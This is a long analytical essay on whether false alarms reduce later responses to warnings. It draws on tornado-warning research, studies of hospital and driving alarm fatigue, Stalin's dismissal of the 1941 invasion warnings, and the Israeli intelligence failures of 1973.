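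Iben Browning, a business consultant with no standing among seismologists, predicted a major earthquake in the central United States for about 3 December 1990. The news media covered the prediction heavily, but no earthquake came. In *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, Major and Atwood found that some people rated the coverage as less believable afterwards and others as more believable. They explained the difference with the theory that people under threat protect their sense of well-being with comforting illusions, which can help them adapt.

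Another paper by Atwood and Major, *Exploring the "Cry Wolf" Hypothesis* (1998), directly tested the effect of false alarms on later warnings, and Trainor and colleagues count it among the studies that found little effect. But an average can hide opposite changes. If a third of a town stops believing warnings and another third believes them more, a survey of average trust can show no cry-wolf effect even though a third of the town is now less likely to act on the next warning.

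### Tornado deaths and tornado surveys

Tornado warnings provide the best field data, because the US National Weather Service records every one and about three in four are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared the casualties of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 with the recent false alarm ratio of the area each one struck. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, including the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning. A rise of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio, roughly the gap between an average area and a fairly bad one, increased expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. (Trainor and colleagues quote Simmons and Sutter's effect as 29 to 40%, which doesn't match these figures.)

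An example with invented numbers shows what that would mean for behaviour. Suppose half the people in a tornado's path take shelter, and shelter reduces their risk of death by 80%. For deaths to rise by 12%, the share who shelter would have to fall from 50% to 41%. For deaths to rise by 29%, it would have to fall to 28%. Either drop would be serious, but unlike the villagers in Aesop's fable, many people would still respond to the warnings.

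Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning lead times had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

Nobody can misremember or embellish casualty figures, but the figures don't show whether anyone heard a warning and ignored it. Simmons and Sutter inferred that from where people died. Where tornadoes are hard for forecasters to identify, they may also be hard for residents to see, which could produce both more false alarms and more deaths without any loss of trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes a forecaster named Spann, who was certain that false alarms killed people in the Birmingham, Alabama, area in 2011, when almost 80% of warnings there were false. His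 opinion comes from experience, but he couldn't see how many people would have sheltered if there had been fewer false alarms.

False alarms could plausibly lead to deaths by reducing trust, and *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) examines this link using a large regional survey. People who thought their warning system made many errors trusted the Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would take protective action after a hypothetical warning. Missed tornadoes lowered trust too, so forecasters who warn less often to protect their reputation may still damage it. The researchers compared the answers with official records and found that perceived errors partly reflected actual errors. The rest depended on people's knowledge and on characteristics such as age and sex. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people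 who already dislike a government agency may be quicker to remember its mistakes. The survey also recorded only what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do in a real tornado.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's average false alarm ratio over about three years. The ratio had no significant influence on how common people thought false alarms were. Almost two-thirds of respondents rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though the actual ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. But the ratio did predict behaviour. In their regression, an increase of ten percentage points was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

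People may respond to a false-alarm record they can't describe because they learn it as a habit, with each uneventful siren making them a little slower to take shelter, even if they never keep count. But differences between the storms could also explain the result. Everyone in a county shares the same false-alarm ratio, so the 804 interviews covered at most 17 different ratios. The events ranged from violent tornadoes in Kansas and Oklahoma to false alarms in Tulsa and Denver, and included an unwarned tornado in the Bronx. If the counties with the highest ratios also happened to have the mildest storms, their residents would have had less reason to shelter. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with 13% of the population. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result.

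Lim and colleagues later failed to reproduce this result. In 2016 they ran four online surveys, with 4,162 adults in twelve south-eastern states, and matched the responses to five years of county records. Respondents estimated on average that 39% of their tornado warnings were false alarms. The true figure for their counties averaged about 87%, and about three in ten respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. As in the earlier survey, the true ratio was unrelated to the perceived one, but this time it also did not predict whether people acted on warnings.

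Sample size doesn't explain this disagreement. If Trainor and colleagues' estimate held across the whole range, people in a county where every warning was false would have about 86% lower odds of acting than people in a county with no false alarms. Even allowing for sampling error, Lim and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile with a fall of much more than half. Their surveys covered far more counties, so their result deserves more weight on this point. But they relied on people's memories of an earlier tornado, which may have been much older than the events Trainor and colleagues asked about. An effect as large as Trainor and colleagues' therefore looks unlikely, though Lim and colleagues' surveys could easily have missed a smaller one.

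Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken action. They had expected the opposite, which Jauernic and Van Den Broeke had found in 2017. Here too, cause and effect may be reversed, since a person who takes shelter at every warning has more wasted trips to remember than one who sleeps through them all.

When a tornado failed to arrive, respondents mostly felt relief and gratitude, and they reported no more anger than during the warning itself. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Some people evidently agreed with both. Among those who had taken no action in an earlier tornado, 33% had not believed the storm was a threat, 21% said they had thought they were safe because of previous experience, and only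 11% had doubted that the alert was accurate. Most of those who ignored a warning had apparently decided that it didn't apply to them, without concluding that the forecaster was wrong.

### Alarm fatigue

The evidence looks different where alarms sound all day. Alarm fatigue is when people who work with frequent alarms, most of which need no action, respond slowly or not at all. A nurse may respond slowly after learning that a particular monitor is usually wrong, which is the cry-wolf effect. Or the nurse may have stopped noticing the sound, which psychologists call habituation, or may believe the alarm but be busy with another patient. All three causes delay the response, but the alarm has lost credibility only in the first case.

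James Bliss and colleagues studied the first cause in experiments in the 1990s. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were genuine. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were genuine. The rest tended to answer all or none.

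Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are genuine is usually a mistake. If the students can't tell genuine alarms from false ones, then under the cost-loss rule they should answer all the alarms or none, depending on how disruptive an interruption is. A student who answers a random quarter of alarms will miss three-quarters of the real emergencies, and most of the alarms they answer will still be false. The experiment does show that trust declines gradually. When reliability falls from 75% to 50%, people become less responsive but don't stop answering.

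Hospitals offer more realistic evidence. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Of the clinical alarms, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ordinary ward needed no action. They then timed nurses' responses when a patient was alone in the room. The more needless alarms the patient had set off in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to answer the next one.

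This is probably the best-known direct evidence of alarm fatigue, but it is a correlation. A child whose monitor has sounded 80 times in two hours may have a loose sensor, and a nurse who has checked it repeatedly has good reason to finish another task first. Nurses may also have too much work on days with many alarms. Bonafide and colleagues acknowledged that workload could have affected response times, and they could not tell from their films what a nurse was thinking.

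Air traffic controllers are the clearest counterexample. Their computers sound an alert when two aircraft appear to be on converging paths. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined radar records for 495 such alerts and found that 45% were false, ranging from 28% at one control centre to 58% at another. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored genuine alerts or responded to them more slowly. They had often seen the conflict coming and redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. Because they could see the traffic for themselves, they could ignore false alerts without missing real conflicts.

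In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed young drivers short dashcam videos of near-collisions and asked them to react as soon as they spotted the hazard. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and three quick beeps helped drivers spot it sooner, even when the beeps came slightly late. The beeps helped most when they came half a second before the hazard appeared. They then saved about 400 milliseconds, during which a car at motorway speed travels more than ten metres. The beeps failed to sound for one hazard in five but still helped when they did sound.

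In the second experiment, 48 new drivers watched videos, half of which were safe, so the beeps could now be false alarms. The beeps were false 20% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group spotted hazards faster with a beep than without one, and the statistical evidence favoured no effect over a small one. False beeps did make drivers answer more quickly on safe videos, so they still heard the beeps but seem not to have used them.

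A false alarm ratio of 20% would be low for tornado warnings, so it is surprising that it could make a warning worthless. But between the experiments, Song and Wolfe also made hazards less common and asked drivers to decide whether there was one at all. Drivers got 93% of the answers right, which left little room for a beep to help. In several earlier simulator studies, false alarms had not reduced drivers' compliance. Song and Wolfe suggest that this was because those drivers had experienced eight false alarms or fewer in a session, while theirs experienced at least 20.

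Song and Wolfe cite analyses of police crash records which found that cars with forward collision warnings crash less often, even though most of those warnings sound when no crash is about to happen. A warning system can apparently annoy its users and lose some of their attention but still prevent accidents.

### Why the effect looks stronger with devices

The most obvious difference is the number of alarms. Bonafide and colleagues recorded about 24 an hour. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, the average respondent's county had received about 13 tornado warnings in five years. The nurses therefore heard about as many alarms in half an hour as those residents got in five years, so they had far more chances to learn that most alarms meant nothing. Habituation also depends on repetition at short intervals, so people are unlikely to get used to a siren that sounds two or three times a year.

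A nurse also finds out quickly whether an alarm was false by looking at the patient, while someone who shelters during a tornado warning may never learn whether a tornado touched down six miles away. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning turns out to be a false alarm. This would explain why people in counties with a false alarm ratio of 87% estimated it at 39%. If people tolerate false alarms partly because they don't know about them, they might be less tolerant of a warner whose errors were well known.

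The burden of responding also varies. An alarm on a ward pulls a nurse away from another patient, so answering every one could do real harm. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes a few minutes and might save a life, so by the cost-loss rule it can be worth doing even at a very high false alarm ratio. Evacuating for a hurricane is a much greater burden because of hotel bills and lost wages, but residents have days to check the forecast, watch the sky and ask the neighbours. Like the air traffic controllers, they don't have to rely on the warner's record alone.

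Part of the contrast comes from how the studies measured responses. Bonafide and colleagues, like Song and Wolfe, timed them, so they could detect people who responded late. Most disaster surveys ask whether people acted, so someone who spent ten minutes looking for confirmation before going to the basement will truthfully say yes. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 55% of respondents said that after a false alarm they would look for more information before deciding what to do.

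Carnation, a small town in Washington State, has a siren to warn residents if the dam upstream fails. The siren has sounded falsely many times. Becker, a resident, told Nautilus that if it went off again she would probably panic at first, then wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. She added that waiting was probably the wrong decision. If the dam failed and she waited but still got out in time, a survey would count her as having heeded the warning.

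## Why did Stalin dismiss correct warnings of the German invasion in 1941?

Joseph Stalin received warnings of a German invasion for almost six months before it came on 22 June 1941. He probably disbelieved them mainly because he suspected that his sources were passing on lies, and because he expected Hitler to defeat Britain, or at least to make demands, before attacking. Many of the warnings also gave dates that passed without an attack, which helps to explain why Stalin thought he could wait, as the cry-wolf effect would predict.

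### From the first report to the last night

Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939. On 18 December 1940, with Britain still undefeated, Hitler signed the plan for Operation Barbarossa, the invasion of the Soviet Union, and told his forces to finish preparing by 15 May 1941. Eleven days later the Soviet military attaché in Berlin, Tupikov, reported that Hitler had ordered preparations for a war that would begin in March.

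Moscow asked for something clearer. On 4 January the attaché's source insisted that the information came from a secret order, not rumour. But the source had not seen the order, and now said "spring" instead of "March". The source also said that the Germans expected to defeat Britain first. The Russian historian Mikhail Meltyukhov, in *Упущенный шанс Сталина* ("Stalin's Missed Chance"), points out that Hitler's plan required the opposite, a victory over the Soviet Union before the war with Britain ended. The first warning was therefore right that Hitler had made a decision, but it gave Stalin a reason to relax while Britain held out.

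On 17 April the Soviet intelligence chief in Prague forwarded a prediction that Germany would attack in the second half of June. It came from a senior German officer who posed as an engineer at the Škoda works and whom Moscow had come to trust. According to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, Stalin sent the report back with a note in red pencil calling it an English provocation.

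Two days later the British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, delivered a message Churchill had written on 3 April. As Viktor Gavrilov recounts in *Канун войны* ("The Eve of War"), Churchill wrote that Germany had begun moving three tank divisions from Romania to southern Poland, then cancelled the transfer after a coup in Yugoslavia. Churchill gave no invasion date and left Stalin to work out what the move meant.

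Richard Sorge, a German journalist in Tokyo who spied for Soviet military intelligence, got his information from the German embassy, where the ambassador, Eugen Ott, was a close friend. Military Review's *1941. Intelligence about the headquarters of the German armies and tank groups* includes a May cable in which Sorge reported that war might begin at the end of the month, but also that the danger might pass for that year. On 31 May he cabled that the attack would come in the latter part of June and that Ott was 95% certain of war. According to a London Review of Books essay on Owen Matthews's biography of Sorge, Stalin marked this message "Suspicious" and had it filed with suspected provocations.

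The best-placed agents, code-named "Starshina" (sergeant-major) and "Korsikanets" (the Corsican), reported from Berlin in mid-June that German preparations were complete. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a Russian archive listing, also includes a 20 June telegram from Sofia about a possible clash on the 21st or 22nd.

| Sent | Source | Date given for the attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
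| 29 December 1940 | Military attaché, Berlin | March 1941 | Passed |
| 4 January 1941 | Military attaché, Berlin | Spring 1941 | Passed |
| 17 April | Intelligence chief, Prague | Second half of June | Correct |
| 19 April | Churchill | None | |
| May | Sorge, Tokyo | End of May, or perhaps not in 1941 | Passed |
| 31 May | Sorge, Tokyo | Latter part of June | Correct |
| 16–17 June | "Starshina" and "Korsikanets", Berlin | 22 June or "at any time" (accounts differ) | Correct |
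| 20 June | Military intelligence, Sofia | 21 or 22 June | Correct |
| 21 June | Gerhard Kegel, German embassy in Moscow | That night | Correct |

Some popular accounts exaggerate the accuracy of Sorge's warnings. Global Village Space, for instance, reports that he named 20 to 22 June as early as 15 May. That is hard to reconcile with a cable from the same month, which suggested that war would begin at the end of May or not at all that year.

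On the evening of 21 June, a German soldier named Alfred Liskow swam across the river Bug and told Soviet border guards that the attack would start at dawn. The defence commissar, Timoshenko, and the chief of the general staff, Zhukov, took a draft order to the Kremlin. Stalin asked whether German generals had sent the deserter to provoke a conflict. Timoshenko said he thought the man was telling the truth, and Stalin agreed to an alert. The alert reached the army commanders in the western border district at about 2:30 a.m., less than two hours before the invasion. German aircraft then destroyed about 1,000 Soviet planes on the ground.

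### Why so many dates were wrong

Writers often repeat that "at least fourteen" specific dates predicted for the invasion had passed by 21 June. The figure appears on the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, in a passage that seems to come from Stephen Kotkin's 2017 biography of Stalin. It does not come from David Murphy, Gabriel Gorodetsky or Barton Whaley, who each wrote a well-known book about the warnings.

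The passage quotes 17 predictions that Stalin had received, 14 of which had failed by the time of the invasion. Of the other three, one ("not today or tomorrow") gave no date, one correctly said the attack would come in summer before the harvest, and one ("either in May or after defeating Britain") had not wholly expired. Only six of the 14 named a single day without hedging. Two had failed by the time of the Prague report in mid-April, and a total of eight had failed by the end of May. Five more expired in the last week before the invasion, including four on 15 June, so the 14 were not all separate disappointments.

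The other popular figure, 87 warnings, appears in Donald Steury's 2006 review of Murphy's *What Stalin Knew*. Steury attributes it to "one count" without naming who counted. He also criticises Murphy for treating too many events as warnings, such as German troop movements in July 1940 that may have had nothing to do with an invasion. Jesse Greenspan writes on History.com that Soviet intelligence named the date exactly or almost exactly at least 47 times in the last ten days. These figures can't be combined into a false alarm ratio, because one counts dates and the others count reports. Meltyukhov adds that editors tended to publish the reports that later events confirmed. If so, the surviving record makes the sources look more accurate than they looked to Stalin. Meltyukhov has his own case to make, since he believes Stalin was planning to attack Germany, but his point about selection doesn't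 depend on that belief.

Many of the warnings that gave wrong dates were probably honest. Hitler had told his forces to be ready by 15 May, then put off the attack while they invaded Yugoslavia and Greece, and settled on 22 June only at the end of April. A spy who reported in February that the invasion would come in mid-May could have been right about the plan at the time. One of the wrong dates was 6 April, when Germany attacked Yugoslavia instead of the Soviet Union.

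Other sources repeated stories that Germany had planted. In September 1940, Alfred Jodl, the German operations chief, ordered that the troop build-up in the east must not give the Russians the impression that Germany was preparing to attack them. German officials gave several innocent explanations, including that the troops were there to be out of range of British bombers and that their movements were a cover for the invasion of Britain. The most damaging story was that Hitler meant to frighten Stalin into concessions and would present an ultimatum before using force. Joseph Goebbels's staff spread a rumour that Hitler would demand a 99-year lease on Ukraine.

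The ultimatum story was effective because it accounted for the evidence that Germany couldn't hide. A bluff would have needed much the same army on the border as an invasion, so each new division did little to show which one Germany planned. "Starshina" and "Korsikanets" both passed the story on, as Gavrilov notes, and so did a double agent working for Germany. An honest agent in Berlin could therefore send Stalin an accurate account of the preparations along with a false reason to wait.

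### How officials treated the reports

Filipp Golikov, who ran military intelligence from July 1940, has the worst reputation of anyone who handled the warnings. According to HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book, he supported Stalin's views by dismissing predictions of an invasion as British or German disinformation. Murphy also accuses him of suppressing or altering reports.

Golikov did pass on some alarming figures. According to another account on Weapons and Warfare, he found that the number of German divisions near the border rose from 70 to 107 in March and April 1941, and that the Balkan campaign had not interrupted the build-up. By June he put the number at 120 to 122. But he also estimated that 122 to 126 divisions faced Britain, which made an attack in the west look just as likely. Germany actually had 154 divisions on the Soviet front.

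On 2 June Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, sent Stalin a detailed description of the German deployments, but concluded that if Germany did want war with the Soviet Union, it would probably make peace with Britain first. Truman Anderson (2000), reviewing Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*, gives this as an example of how the best-informed officials combined accurate facts with soothing predictions. On 21 June Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, still reported that he considered an attack unlikely, though the British had shown him evidence of the German troop concentrations.

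These officials had reason to be careful. Ivan Proskurov, Golikov's predecessor, had insisted on telling Stalin the truth. He lost his post in 1940, and a firing squad shot him in October 1941, while Golikov prospered. Jan Berzin, the earlier chief who had sent Sorge to Japan, died the same way in 1938. Pavel Fitin recalled in a 1970 memoir, published in English as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), that Moscow had summoned home almost all the heads of its foreign stations in 1938 and 1939 and "repressed" many of them. Fitin himself had joined the foreign intelligence service only in October 1938 and was running it seven months later.

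The purge may have damaged both the officers' courage and Stalin's trust in the agents. If Berzin was a traitor, as the secret police claimed, the spies he had recruited were suspect too. In 1961, after watching a film about Sorge with Golikov, Zhukov asked him why he had kept Sorge's reports from the general staff. Golikov asked in reply what would have happened if Sorge had been a double agent.

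Some warnings reached Stalin despite officials' fear. On 17 June he summoned Fitin and his superior, Merkulov, to discuss the latest report from Berlin. Stalin asked what kind of man the source was. Fitin answered that he was a well-informed anti-Nazi German in the Air Ministry and that there was no reason to doubt him. After a long pause Stalin said "Disinformation!" and dismissed them. The two men cabled Berlin to check the report, but the invasion began before they had an answer.

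Fitin remembered that this report named 22 June. According to the published document that Gavrilov cites, the agents wrote only that a blow could come "at any time". Fitin was writing almost thirty years later and may have added the date in hindsight.

Historians also disagree about which reports Stalin insulted in his notes. According to the London Review of Books essay, he responded to Sorge's cable by telling Golikov to send his source to his "fucking mother". Gavrilov links a rude reaction to the Berlin report of 17 June. He also quotes a note about an "English provocation", much like the one on the Prague report, but dates it to 21 June. Stalin may have written much the same thing twice, or later writers may have attached one note to two reports.

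### What the failed dates can explain

Germany needed to attack early enough to fight before winter, so each quiet week gave Stalin some reason to think he had escaped for the year. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that on 1 April he put the chance of an attack in 1941 at 60%, spread evenly over the next fifteen weeks, or 4% a week. By 17 June, after eleven quiet weeks, he could reasonably have felt safer about the year as a whole, because the chance of an attack in 1941 would have fallen to 29%. But the chance of an attack in the coming week would have risen to 7%, higher than in any earlier week.

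This calculation also leaves out the German army, which kept growing as the predicted dates passed. A failed date was a reason to trust its source less, but the German divisions were still on the border. Because the danger was greater with each new date, the lack of an attack on earlier dates was weaker evidence that none would come on the next.

Gavrilov thinks the constantly shifting invasion dates irritated Stalin, which is plausible. The changing dates also let him choose among forecasts. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, the historian Kirill Anderson says Stalin preferred reports that put the war later because he hoped for more time to prepare. By the last week, several sources gave the right date, but little distinguished them from the sources that had been just as sure of 15 June.

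In the surviving notes, Stalin accused his sources of deceit, not of getting earlier dates wrong, so a good record did little to protect a source from his suspicion. If the note on the Prague report dates from April, he dismissed a trusted agent as a tool of the British when only two of the fourteen predicted invasion dates had passed without an attack.

Stalin's government continued to distrust good sources even after the invasion. Kim Philby, Anthony Blunt and the other Soviet spies in Britain sent so much high-quality material that officials in Moscow suspected them of being double agents. Their accuracy aroused suspicion without any earlier false alarm.

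The sources had also made mistakes. Sorge had recently pointed to the end of May for the invasion, and the Berlin agents had passed on the false story that Germany would issue an ultimatum before attacking. The sources look much more reliable now than they did on 17 June, when Stalin could not know which of their reports would prove true.

### Britain, two fronts and the ultimatum

Stalin had good reasons to distrust the British. They wanted him in the war, and according to a 2013 review of Gorodetsky's *Grand Delusion*, they had earlier refused him a defence pact, supported Finland against him and planned to bomb his oil fields at Baku. On 18 April, the day before delivering Churchill's message, Cripps gave the Soviets a memorandum suggesting that if the war dragged on, some people in Britain might want to end it on German terms. That would have left Hitler free to expand eastwards. Three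 weeks later Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain to seek peace, and the British government kept quiet about what he had said. Gorodetsky found that the British deliberately played on Soviet fears of a separate peace.

A warning from Churchill was therefore weak evidence by itself, and Stalin was right to discount it. But that doesn't justify his rejection of what his own spies told him from Berlin, Prague and Tokyo. To dismiss their reports too, he had to assume that someone was feeding them lies. Steury observes that once Stalin believed in such a conspiracy, he took any ambiguity in a report as confirmation. After that, no report could have changed his mind, however reliable its source had been.

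Stalin also had reason to believe that Germany would avoid a war on two fronts. Such a war had helped to ruin Germany in the First World War, and in 1941 Germany depended on Soviet supplies that an invasion would cut off. Stalin assumed that Hitler would act as a cautious German leader would, but Hitler expected to win in a few months and so did not think he was repeating the mistake.

Of all these beliefs, the expectation of an ultimatum best explains why Stalin waited so long. If Hitler was going to make demands before attacking, Stalin didn't need to decide which predicted date was right, because the demands would alert him. Many British officials also expected an ultimatum, some even after decoded German messages had revealed orders for war. They had no reason to fear Stalin and didn't share his suspicions of Britain, so the theory must have been persuasive in its own right. Stalin held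 on to it until the evening before the invasion. In the final week his foreign minister, Molotov, asked to visit Berlin and was put off. On 21 June the Soviet embassy there telephoned the German foreign ministry every half hour, trying to arrange a meeting with the minister, who was avoiding the meeting.

Murphy gives more weight to two letters in which Hitler supposedly assured Stalin, on his honour as head of state, that the troops in the east were not there to attack him. Zhukov said in 1966 that Stalin had shown him such a letter. Steury accepts that some may doubt that the letters are genuine, so they are a weak basis for the whole explanation.

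Historians still disagree about how much of this was specific to Stalin. Geoffrey Roberts argues that Stalin had a political rationale, while Uri Bar-Joseph (2018), replying to Roberts, defends an explanation based on Stalin's personality. The British officials' mistake supports Roberts on the ultimatum. But a political rationale less easily explains why Stalin treated reliable agents as liars, or why his generals thought it dangerous to contradict him. Zhukov recalled that anyone who told Stalin he was wrong might be taken straight from the building "to have coffee with Beria".

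Subordinates' fear of speaking up explains only part of Stalin's inaction, because he heard the essential warning from Fitin on 17 June and from his generals on 21 June. Even if he half believed them, he had a reason not to mobilise the army, because he thought doing so might provoke the attack he wanted to avoid. By the cost-loss rule, a precaution that could cause the disaster is worth taking only when the disaster is already close to certain.

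That argument partly justifies avoiding a general mobilisation, but it is much weaker against smaller steps such as dispersing aircraft or letting troops occupy their defences. Stalin allowed some camouflage and some movement of reserves, but he would not let troops near the border take up combat positions. When commanders in the Kiev district moved men forward on their own initiative, Zhukov ordered them back and demanded to know who had given the order. The restraint gained the Soviet Union nothing, because on 22 June Hitler accused it of attacking first anyway.

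## Did earlier false alarms blunt the war warnings of 1973 and 2022?

Earlier false alarms probably helped to delay Israel's response in October 1973, because its leaders had come to rely on the intelligence chief who had dismissed the previous alarm. They still believed their best spy. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American officials named dates that passed without an invasion, and many people remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons. Yet most of the leaders and officials who doubted the warnings had other reasons.

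### The alarms of December 1972 and May 1973

In 1967 Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Anwar Sadat, who became Egypt's president in 1970, repeatedly threatened war if he could not get Sinai back by negotiation. He called 1971 the "year of decision", but it ended with neither a war nor a settlement. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a history for the CIA, writes that Sadat had "cried wolf" so often that analysts could reasonably take his threats for a bargaining tactic. Unlike the boy in Aesop's fable, though, Sadat was the one threatening to attack, so he stood to gain if Israel stopped believing him.

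Israel's own spies also raised an alarm in November 1972, when sources working for Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire across the Suez Canal at the end of December. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* summarises the meetings that followed. Eli Zeira, the new head of military intelligence, put the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero". The chief of staff, David Elazar, accepted this but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat could do "illogical and stupid things". Golda Meir, the prime minister, thought war illogical but possible. Sadat dropped the plan for the time being, and the ceasefire held.

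The next alarm came from Ashraf Marwan, a highly placed Mossad source and a son-in-law of Nasser, Sadat's predecessor. In April 1973, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, he urgently warned that war was imminent, and other reports pointed to mid-May. Zeira told the government on 24 April that the likelihood of Egypt opening fire in May was "very small", according to minutes quoted by INSS, an Israeli research institute. Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, still prepared the army for war, in an alert known as Blue-White, but Egypt did not attack.

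The Times of Israel's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) reports that insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had kept his cool, and that neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge his analyses afterwards. It later emerged that Sadat had intended to attack in May but postponed the war because his Syrian partner, Hafez Assad, wanted a few months to absorb new Soviet tanks and anti-aircraft missiles.

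The newspaper concludes that Zeira had been right for the wrong reasons, which is slightly unfair. He had said that the Arabs would not fight because they knew they were not ready, and Assad's army was not ready. Zeira's mistake was to assume that this would last. Each Soviet delivery increased the danger, so the absence of war in May was poor evidence that there would be none in October.

Yoav Gelber rejects much of this story in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013). Using minutes from the time, he argues that Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent in the spring of 1973. The army's call-up of reservists is usually counted as part of the alert, but he says they were needed for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. If so, the false alarm cost much less than people suppose, because calling up reservists takes them away from their jobs and is the expensive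 part of any alert. Gelber also finds that the government told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. In his view, Israeli leaders had an accurate long-range warning that spring and ignored it when the time came.

### How a false alarm rewards the doubter

A false alarm hurts the credibility of the person who raised it and helps that of anyone who dismissed it. Zeira deserved only a little credit for being right in May. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had put the chance of war that month at 5% and Dayan had put it at 30%. Zeira would then have given a quiet month a 95% chance, and Dayan 70%. A listener who began undecided between them should have ended up favouring Zeira by only 58% to 42%.

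Doubters also build up impressive records because wars are rare. About 330 weeks passed between the end of the 1967 war and the attack of October 1973. An analyst who knew nothing about Egypt could have predicted every Monday that no all-out war would start that week, and would have been wrong only once.

Asking why May was quiet would have been a better test of Zeira's judgement. If Sadat had been bluffing, Israel could relax a little. If he had postponed the attack, Israel should have expected a stronger one later. If the alert had deterred him, as Gelber says most people in Israel and the West came to believe, the army should have repeated it at the next sign of danger. Penney mentions another possibility, that negotiations had averted an attack. Only a bluff would have justified much calm in October, and in the summer of 1973 nobody in Israel could be sure that Sadat had been bluffing.

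### October 1973

In late September, Egypt announced a military exercise near the canal for the first week of October. Convoys arrived every night, and the noise of heavy machinery kept the Israeli soldiers opposite awake. Foreign intelligence services had already given Israel 11 war warnings that month when King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly on 25 September to see Meir. The Times of Israel reports that he warned of a joint Egyptian and Syrian attack, though Brookings notes that his exact words are still disputed.

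The CIA had similar information. On 29 September it circulated a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions. Its bulletin for 6 October, the day the war began, still said that neither side "appears to be bent on initiating hostilities".

By 5 October most of the senior Israeli analysts who covered Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but their leaders did not know this. The summary they received from military intelligence put the probability at "low" and even "lower than low", according to the Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry. Another warning arrived that afternoon, 22 hours before the attack. *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, from the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, says it changed nothing because of an "entrenched conception". Despite the low estimate, Elazar put the regular army on high alert that day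 and reinforced the front, according to Even (2019) in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, but the reservists stayed at home.

That night Marwan met Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, in London. The telegram that followed, translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, reported that Egypt and Syria would attack towards evening on 6 October. Meir's military secretary woke her with the news at 3:50 a.m. According to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, the message shifted estimates from "low probability" to "near certainty", and Meir decided on a full mobilisation. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, four hours earlier than the army expected.

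A simple cry-wolf effect does not fit these events. Marwan had wrongly warned of war in the spring, yet Israel's leaders acted within hours when he warned them again in October. The false alarm may have made them slower to act on weaker sources in September, but nobody can test that.

### Fixed ideas, and a promise of more warning

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the surprise, none of them earlier false alarms. Military intelligence held to what Israelis called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not attack until it had enough aircraft to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. Zeira had promised the army enough notice of any war to call up its reserves in an orderly way. His analysts explained the huge forces at the front as a defensive deployment by Syria and an exercise by Egypt. This last error resembles the cry-wolf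 effect, because Egypt had held similar exercises before without going to war.

The conception was older than the May alert. The commission found that it had taken hold before Zeira's appointment, and he had relied on much the same reasoning in December 1972. Gelber adds that the arrival of Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter jets in Egypt in April had already met the condition about aircraft, so the conception should have been abandoned that spring. Zeira therefore already held his opinion before the false alarm, but the alarm probably changed how much weight others gave it. Dayan and Elazar overrode his advice and prepared for war in May, but largely deferred to him in October. That contrast is the best evidence that the false alarm mattered, though it is only one comparison and Gelber's account of the spring weakens it.

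Zeira's promise of notice also made waiting look better than mobilizing. Suppose that calling up the reserves costs 1 unit, that an attack which finds them at home causes a loss of 20, and that the chance of war is 10%. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of 2 units, so by the cost-loss rule the army should call them up. But if a later warning is certain to arrive in time, the average cost of waiting is only 0.1, because the army pays for a call-up only when war is coming. If the later warning arrives in time only half the time, the average rises to 1.05, slightly more than the cost of calling up the reserves immediately. Israel's decision depended on how far its leaders trusted Zeira's promise, and the commission found no grounds for such an absolute assurance.

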